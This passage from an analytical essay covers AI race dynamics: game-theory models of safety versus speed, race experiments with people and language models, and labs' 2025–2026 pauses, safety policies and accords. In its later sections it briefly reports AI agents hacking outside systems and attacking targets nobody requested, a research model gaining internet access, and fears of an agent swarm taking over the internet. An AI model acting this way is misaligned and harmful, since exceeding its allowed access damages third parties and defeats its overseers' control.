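A gap in benchmark points does not show how much safety work a leading lab can do and still stay ahead. In these models, a lead of 1 means that a rival could only just catch up by dropping all its precautions. If safety work mainly slows a lab down, the lead is roughly the time a rival takes to catch up divided by the time a lab would save by dropping that work.

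For example, suppose the leader is two months ahead, about the lag between the three top labs in April 2026. Suppose also that e is 0.5 and the best score always wins. If dropping all safety work would save a lab three months, the lead is 0.67, and the leader chooses complete safety. If it would save a year, the lead is 0.17, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.33. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the time saved, and the saving probably grows as models become more dangerous and require more testing.

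Enmity (e) depends on what the winner gains. If rivals can copy every advance within months, a lab that comes second loses some profit, a small loss compared with a catastrophe. With e at 0.05, even the leader in the one-year example would choose complete safety. Two level labs would too, as long as luck still affects who wins, for example with m at 10. If the winner might gain permanent control instead, e could be close to 1.

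A close race is therefore most dangerous when the labs are tied but one could still pull ahead, and the winner takes something its rivals can't get back. The danger also depends on how a lab views its rivals. If it thinks a competitor would misuse a powerful AI system, it may consider that competitor's victory nearly as bad as a disaster, even if its own profits wouldn't suffer.

In most of these models, the players also choose their precautions only once, so they can't agree to slow down and then respond if one of them breaks the agreement, as they could in a repeated game.

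### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played the heads of two competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

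The table shows what a player earned in each round, in the experiment's own currency.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The player who had moved furthest by the end of the race won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or shared it in a tie. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

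Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. In both groups, 56 percent of choices were unsafe. People's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time.

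The results about rivals and race position come from later, exploratory analyses. In the clearest result, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high right after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). The estimated effect was reversed after a player's own unsafe choice, and also in a simpler analysis that assumes position always has the same effect.

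Unsafe development moves players ahead, so people who like to take risks tend to end up in the lead. This can hide any tendency of those behind to take more risks. An experiment could separate the two effects by assigning starting positions at random.

These results give some support to the claim that falling behind makes people less careful, but they do not show whether being evenly matched does. The analyses tested for a steady change in risk-taking from far behind to far ahead, so they could not detect a peak when players were level. Every player had a rival throughout, so the experiment also could not measure the effect of competition itself.

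The game did make unsafe choices tempting in a close race. If both players choose safe development for nine rounds, each earns 59 units. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player's expected payoff rises to about 99 units. A small breach of safety is therefore enough to break a tie, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a setback in the game hurts only the winner, while a disaster in that model hurts everyone.

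### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and found no common pattern. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent. People had chosen it 56 percent of the time.

They also tested two of the models in races with three to five players. The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development, by its position in the race before the choice.

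| Model | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, while position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. But when the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed. Leaders made unsafe choices 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for players in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that unsafe choices had put the model in the lead, which is the same difficulty as in the human experiment. Their analysis also counts players tied for first as leaders, so it can't show whether a tie is more dangerous than a clear lead.

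Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of having more competitors.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test by Pham and colleagues, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. A model that makes such mistakes may choose unsafe development without understanding that it is behind. The prompt affected the models' choices much more than their position in the race did. Across the models tested with a full range of personas, changing the executive persona from very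 cautious to very risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

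## Is it easier for evenly matched rivals to agree to slow down?

Agreeing to slow down is easier for evenly matched labs in one respect, because neither has to give up a lead. Whether the agreement holds depends mostly on how dangerous racing is and how soon each lab would notice a breach. Fast followers outside the agreement also limit how much it can achieve.

### Would each lab stop if the other did?

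In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab races regardless of what its rival does, but in a coordination game it races only if its rival does.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not. In their model, two countries each develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a normal or an accelerated rate. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same rate, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs also fall by c, which represents the added danger.

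A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a coordination game if it is smaller. The table shows one country's expected payoff when A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, which makes the gain 12.

| | Shared cost of 5 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
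| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |
| It holds back alone | 53 | 38 |

If the cost is 5, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, but if the cost is 20, holding back is better as long as the other country does too.

Fast copying can turn the first game into the second. If the loser can soon reproduce most of what the winner has, the loser's payoff, B, might be 90 instead of 40. The gain from accelerating alone then falls from 12 to 2, so a shared cost of 5 is enough to make holding back worthwhile. A tie that one lab can break has the opposite effect, because the winner keeps far more than the loser.

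In this model, somebody always builds AGI, so holding back only makes the race slower and safer. The calculation is different for an agreement not to build it at all. Suppose not building is worth 0 to both sides, and a side that builds alone gains 1 if its system is safe and loses k if it causes a disaster. Building alone is a mistake if the probability of disaster is above 1 / (1 + k). That threshold is 50 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 20 percent if it is four times as bad, and 5 percent if it is nineteen times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses if nobody builds.

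The value of k for a lab is unclear. For humanity it may be enormous, but a company can't lose more than it has, and its leaders may expect to gain a great deal personally from winning. Labs also disagree about the danger. If k is 19, a lab that puts the probability of disaster at 2 percent will build even if its rival puts it at 20 percent and would prefer to stop. An agreement therefore has to satisfy the least worried lab.

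In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Statements like this don't show whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because players in one also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. To tell, we would need to know whether a lab would keep to an agreed pause even if it could secretly break it.

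Even in a prisoner's dilemma, players can show restraint if they meet repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI may arrive. Suppose the chance of that is 10 percent per round, the shared loss is 5, and both countries accelerate for good once either is caught accelerating. A country that breaks the agreement and is caught after one round gains 12 only if AGI arrives in that round, so its average gain is 1.2. But it is then certain to bear the loss of 5 eventually.

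If the breach stays hidden for five rounds, its expected gain rises to 4.9, still just below the cost. At six rounds the gain is 5.6, which exceeds the cost, so the agreement fails. These figures leave out what countries earn before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues show that these earnings can sustain or break an agreement, depending on whether countries earn more by holding back or by accelerating. AI labs probably earn more by accelerating, because their customers pay more for better models.

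### When can level firms pace together?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each vary their speed from 0 (a complete stop) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

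Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader either slows down and waits for it or races on for some time first, whichever leaves the leader better off. Once the firms are level, they advance together at the speed of safety research. If they are already a little beyond the safe point, both stop until safety research catches up. But if they are far beyond it, waiting is no longer worthwhile and both race forever, so firms can put off pacing until it is too late.

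Although the strategy is meant to produce restraint, the follower keeps racing. If it slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up, and would be less willing to wait at all.

One numerical case shows how this works. Let α be 2, β be 1 and g be 0.5, and let future profits lose value at a rate r of 3. The effective hazard h is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety research, the value of each course, per unit of current profit, is

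Both pace forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.400

Both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h) = 1 / (2 + h).

If h is 0.9, racing is worth 0.345, and both firms would be better off pacing. But that doesn't mean they will pace.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

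The boundaries between these cases lie at hazards of 0.5 and 1. If both firms slow down from full speed to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, so slowing down together is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of at least 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, or 1, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profit. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

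At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer that both slow down, but neither should slow down if it expects the other to race. At a hazard above 1, a leader gains by slowing down no matter what its rival does, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Below 0.5, threats don't help either. A firm might threaten to race forever if its rival breaks the agreement, but both firms already prefer a permanent race to pacing.

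The same case shows why being level helps. Suppose the leader is at the safe point and its rival is behind. The leader can either pace until its rival catches up, after which both pace, or race forever. The table gives the value of each option to the leader. A lead of 0.1 is the progress a firm makes in a tenth of a period at full speed.

| Size of the lead | Wait, then pace together | Race forever |
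|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |

A leader does better by waiting for its rival to catch up than by racing forever only if its lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead, it would have to give up too much before the benefits of pacing began. The leader also has to trust that its rival will slow down after catching up. If the rival kept racing, a leader with a lead of 0.1 would get a payoff of only 0.340 by waiting, less than by racing from the start.

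Faster safety research also makes pacing easier, because firms give up less by staying level with it. Suppose the hazard beyond the safe point is a constant 0.45. If safety research runs at half of full speed, this hazard is below the lower boundary, and the firms race. If safety research runs at 0.8 of full speed, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing is the only one of the two patterns that is an equilibrium.

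The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took into account the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

### Why hidden models weaken restraint

A lab knows about its own models before anyone else does, which gives it time to break an agreement unnoticed. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between the development of a model and its release. They assume that a rival learns of the model only when it is released, and that the model earns no money and creates no danger before then.

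A firm that secretly races builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. Its rival then races too, but at the same speed, so the lead never shrinks. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of breaking the agreement is

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

If rivals see everything immediately, breaking the agreement is worth 0.345, less than the 0.400 from pacing. Breaking it is worth 0.382 if rivals see what happened 0.3 periods late, and 0.410 if they see it a full period late. The agreement holds only if this lag is shorter than about 0.61 periods.

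Firms can tolerate less secrecy when the danger is smaller. At a hazard of 0.6, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than 0.09 periods, whereas at a hazard of 1 or more they can sustain it however long the lag is. Labs that consider the danger moderate therefore need to know much more about each other than labs that consider it extreme.

This probably understates the problem for AI labs, because a lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside a lab, such as METR's, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. This helps only if rivals learn what the evaluators find.

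### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't resume development once they stop. The danger in this model comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. The firms then keep earning money from what they have already built.

Having a close rival makes firms stop later, even if each can see exactly what the other is doing. In one of the paper's examples, the firms share a market according to their capabilities, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about 49 percent per period. With moderate rivalry, a firm whose only rival is stuck at the starting point stops after 1.9 periods, with a 44 percent chance of disaster by then. Two evenly matched firms may go on for up to 3.5 periods, by which time the chance is 78 percent. Both firms would be better off if they both stopped sooner, but the one that stopped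 first would lose customers to the other.

A second example shows how long a firm must take to notice that its rival has stopped before racing forever becomes an equilibrium. The hazard is 1 per period from the start, so both firms would rather stop immediately if they could stop together. Racing forever is worth 1.18 to each. The next table gives the value of stopping first if the other firm stops as soon as it notices.

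| Average time before the other firm notices | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 2 periods | 3.24 |
| 15 periods | 1.18 |
| It never notices | 0.74 |

A firm therefore benefits from stopping first only if the other firm notices within 15 periods on average. The limit is this long because racing is extremely dangerous for the firms in this example. If the hazard were 2, the limit would be 35 periods.

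Even when stopping is worthwhile, each firm would rather stop second, because it gains ground after its rival has stopped. Both may therefore delay, each hoping the other will go first. The delay is short if each firm quickly learns what the other is doing, since a firm that holds out then gains little.

Trust matters as well as detection. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. In the same example, with an average detection time of 2 periods, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is reasonable:

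- Below about 9 percent, reasonable firms race until disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together at once or race forever.
- Above 17 percent, it pays to stop first, and the chance that two reasonable firms race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows.

These percentages are low only because racing is so dangerous in the example. For a less dangerous technology, a firm would need more trust before it risked stopping.

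Faster detection can make agreement harder. If trust is about 8 percent and detection takes more than 2.3 periods on average, the two firms can agree to stop on the same day. With faster detection, the agreement fails because checking takes so little time that each firm is tempted to keep going that day and see whether the other has really stopped. Restraint becomes possible again only when detection takes less than about 0.56 periods, which is fast enough for a firm to stop first and expect its rival to follow. Labs that trust each other little may therefore gain nothing from a modest improvement in monitoring.

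### Sharing technology with a follower

Unequal rivals could also agree that the leader will share some technology and the follower will give up the race. In a preliminary working paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to develop them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

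In the model, two states do research that brings ordinary advances and might at any point produce a transformative AI. Research by either can also cause accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it passes an older one to the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

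*The IAEA Solution* finds that when the rewards of winning are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is "neither too large nor too small". In one example, the bargain works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the follower has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its discoveries.

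Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach, because the leader will give up more to be certain of winning when losing is worse. If the follower would lose less by coming second, it accepts second place at any gap, but the leader has little to fear from a race and refuses to share. The result also requires that discoveries are frequent, that each is unlikely to be decisive, and that ordinary advances are neither worthless nor extremely valuable. If ordinary advances are worth little, there is no upper limit on the gap, because a follower that is far enough behind gives up.

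A leader can sometimes get a follower to agree to slow down by sharing technology, even when payment would fail. A follower that takes money and stops its research falls further behind every year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The follower can foresee this, so it doesn't agree. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the bargain holds even when the leader can't observe the follower's research, or the follower can't observe the leader's discoveries. A follower that researches in secret has to pay for the work and risks an accident that would expose it, while the bargain already gives it the leader's older technology.

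Labs at the top of the rankings are probably too close for one to accept second place in return for something from the leader. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has much reason to do so when it could be first a few months later. The gap between American and Chinese labs is larger, but Chinese labs already use distillation and published research to get much of what an American lab could offer. The leader would have to offer something harder to copy, such as chips.

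### How much slower would a common rule be?

A common rule would limit every lab's speed at once, so none would lose ground to the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much difference such a rule would make during a "takeoff", the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

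Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys all three. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower takeoff gives researchers more time to make each new level of capability safe.

Each lab compares the benefit of another month of delay with its cost. If N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value, a lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the total hazard of the takeoff by at least

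N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this is about 8.3 percent, of which the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points. Under a common rule, no lab gains or loses ground by waiting, and the labs count the whole hazard. They therefore accept another month if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

| | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
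|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research share has to fall so far because computing power keeps growing. A slower lab has many more chips by the time it reaches each later stage, so cutting its research share from 50 to 25 percent adds only about four months to the takeoff.

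One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the common rule would bring. Gan also expects safety audits such as those in the White House Accord not to slow the race, because a lab would still gain as much by speeding up.

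The calibration is illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the value of κ that makes racing labs spend half their computing power on capability. How fast labs race is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates only how much slower they would go under a common rule. If the probability of catastrophe when labs race is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it, to about 4 percent.

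In the model, convergence could also slow labs down without any agreement. If a head start raised a lab's odds of winning half as much, because customers could easily switch to a rival that caught up, the takeoff would last 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If a head start raised those odds twice as much, labs would spend all they could on capability and finish in under 15 months.

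### What if labs published everything?

In Gan's model, labs would have no reason to race if they all published every result immediately. They would work from the same knowledge, so one lab's research would advance the others just as much and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also add to a danger they all faced equally, so each lab would weigh the whole danger against the benefit of finishing sooner. The labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without having to enforce one.

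This is equivalent to instant copying. In practice, copying takes a few months, which still gives the first lab a head start. Gan also notes that labs would keep some research private and that publication would help foreign rivals. A lab that published while a rival did not would fall behind, so the labs would still need an agreement to publish.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is AI systems escaping human control. Publication could increase other dangers, such as attacks by people who download a capable model, so a policy that slows the race might still make AI more dangerous overall.

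### More labs, and followers who don't join

An agreement to slow down need not be harder to reach with more labs, provided each lab can perfectly observe what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for perfect observation in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms. When one firm stops, the others see it, and each knows that the rest will see if it stops too. This reasoning carries through to the last firm, which has no reason to continue alone.

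When trust is limited, an agreement to slow down becomes much less reliable as the number of rivals grows. If each rival has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 90 percent with one rival, 66 percent with four and 39 percent with nine.

In Gan's model, labs without an agreement also race harder when there are more of them. Two labs take about 28 months to complete the takeoff, with a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Four or five labs put as much computing power into capability as they can and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 percent probability of catastrophe. These figures assume that each lab accounts for an equal share of a fixed total danger, so each has less reason to be careful when there are more labs. If each extra lab adds to the total danger instead, labs may slow down somewhat, but the overall risk still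 rises with each added lab up to five, the most Gan tested.

A follower that stays outside an agreement limits how far the others can slow down. The closest equivalent in *Racing to Ruin* is a rival that never stops. In the example with a hazard of 1, a firm that is sure it faces such a rival gets 0.74 by stopping and 1.18 by racing, so it races. An outsider that is still behind is less of a problem, because the leading labs can slow down for a while before it overtakes them.

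How long the leading labs can slow down before an outsider catches up depends on how much of the outsider's progress comes from copying them. Suppose the leaders normally make one month of progress per month, an open-weight developer makes 0.6 months of progress per month through its own research, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The developer then stays four months behind. If the leaders slow to 0.7, the gap shrinks towards one month and the developer eventually slows to 0.7 too, because it has less to copy. If the leaders stop completely, the developer overtakes them after about five months and continues at 0.6.

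An agreement among the leaders can therefore slow the frontier only to the speed that outsiders can reach on their own. If distillation is the main reason Chinese labs have kept up, as American officials believe, a slowdown by American labs would slow Chinese ones too. If Chinese labs rely more on their own engineering, American labs would mostly be giving up their lead by slowing down.

An outsider that took the lead might still decide to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader slows down even if its rival keeps racing, provided the hazard is high enough. But the outsider would have to believe in the danger. If its models are open-weight, its own restraint may not be enough, because anyone else with enough chips could continue training them. An agreement that covered only the original developer would not prevent this.

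## What have closely matched labs done in practice?

In 2025 and 2026, the leading labs both raced and held back. They released models sooner in response to rivals, and they wrote safety policies that let them relax their own precautions if a competitor takes too few. From April 2026, they also withheld some models from the public, paused training and signed voluntary safety commitments. Of these measures, only OpenAI's two pauses slowed model development, and they lasted less than four weeks in total.

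### Reacting to a rival's release

OpenAI's clearest reaction to a rival came in late 2025. On 18 November, Google took the lead on the ECI with Gemini 3 Pro. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days after losing it, when it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

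A lab can't train a new flagship from scratch in three weeks, so OpenAI must already have done most of the work. A rival's release can therefore change when a lab launches a model without changing how fast the lab does research. The release may still affect safety, because the easiest way to launch sooner is to shorten the period after training, when labs do much of their testing.

Claude Mythos and OpenAI's latest updates had left Google trying to catch up by mid-August 2026, according to TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) recalls that some people had earlier worried that Google was pulling away from everyone else. He suspects that internal politics, a lack of focus and interest in other parts of AI all contributed to its falling behind. Google took first place on the Artificial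 Analysis index in late October, but lost it within three weeks. It behaved like a follower in models of competition that allow leapfrogging, where falling behind doesn't give a firm reason to quit.

Microsoft and Amazon have been less determined. According to Siegler, the chief executives of both have said publicly that they are comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier, although both companies still have teams trying to build frontier models. They resemble the discouraged laggards in the economic models, but they have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit whichever wins.

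### Less time for testing

In April 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, an article in the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to look for dangers in its new models, down from months. The people the newspaper interviewed blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true. Automated tests take less time, but testers may still need weeks to discover a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

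Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, on 25 March 2025 and published the model's safety results about three weeks later. The model led the ECI for 22 days, so its lead was nearly over or had just ended when the results came out. When leads last only a few weeks, a lab that delays a release to finish its safety report may lose most of its lead.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives can ignore warnings for many reasons, so this alone doesn't show that a close race was to blame.

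### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. All three have included clauses about what other developers do.

| Policy | Situation | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions substantially |
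| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements |

Between 2023 and 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to its safeguards from only an emergency in which a hostile state had to be stopped to any case of a careless competitor. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little to a danger someone else had already created, so it "might decide to lower" its safeguards. It promised to admit how large the overall risk was and to press the US government to act.

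OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no such exception. The company added one in 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements", but it would first have to confirm that the competitor had released such a system, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to stay more protective than the competitor.

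The last condition prevents the kind of undercutting that drives safety to zero in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose two labs have safety levels of 0.9 and 0.5 and both follow OpenAI's rule. The rule allows the more careful lab to drop to just above 0.5 but does not allow the other to drop at all. The least careful developer therefore sets a floor for everyone else. An open-weight developer can set that floor very low, because it loses control of a model once the weights are public.

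Convergence makes these exceptions easier to use. If competitors follow within months rather than a year, as GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview in building complete exploits, the leading lab can sooner point to a competitor with the same dangerous capability. OpenAI would still have to show that relaxing its safeguards added little risk, which is hard if its models are more capable or have far more users than the competitor's.

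Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026. It had originally promised not to train a more dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards. According to *Time*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the new version commits Anthropic to delaying development only if its leaders both consider the company the front-runner and think the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first condition is hard to meet in a close race. When Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the ECI in November 2026, either could have argued that it was not clearly ahead.

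### Models held back and training paused

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability. This gave them a chance to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

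Restricting access to Mythos Preview delayed Anthropic's sales but not its research, because its own staff could use the model throughout. Competitors could not distil the model during that time. Anthropic gave up revenue for about two months but may have protected its technical lead. No rule required it to withhold the model or to keep withholding it.

OpenAI went further and, on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Siegler reports that the company was working through possible misalignment problems, meaning its models might pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI called the pause "pacing".

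The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

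OpenAI kept selling and launching products in the meantime. On 29 September, during the second pause, it presented a new personal assistant and other products at its developer conference, and the next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol. A lab can therefore pause its most dangerous work without leaving the market.

### Calls to slow down

Demis Hassabis and Amodei discussed a slowdown on stage at Davos in January 2026, but neither committed his company to anything. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei thought that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the pace would become a matter between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out. But he did not expect China to slow down. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that Amodei at the time thought a slowdown was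 fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed.

During the summer, employees at the leading labs began campaigning for "pacing the frontier". Hassabis proposed a standards body to test frontier models from the whole industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

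Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to, including systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

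His plan had three parts. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators that access. Puel calls this the first time a lab had promised to act alone, but considers the step modest. OpenAI had already paused some training on its own in August, though it had not promised to do so again.

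Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. By late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed the campaign's open letter. The letter urges the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require. It doesn't commit its signatories or their employers to slowing down.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress write pacing into law. His proposal includes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In June, he had already called for a law on testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described political institutions as wise but very slow.

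Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His answer on China, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. His case for restraint therefore relies on a lead over Chinese labs, and would be weaker if fast copying erased that lead.

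### What the voluntary commitments require

On 29 September, executives from six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should oversee the whole process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

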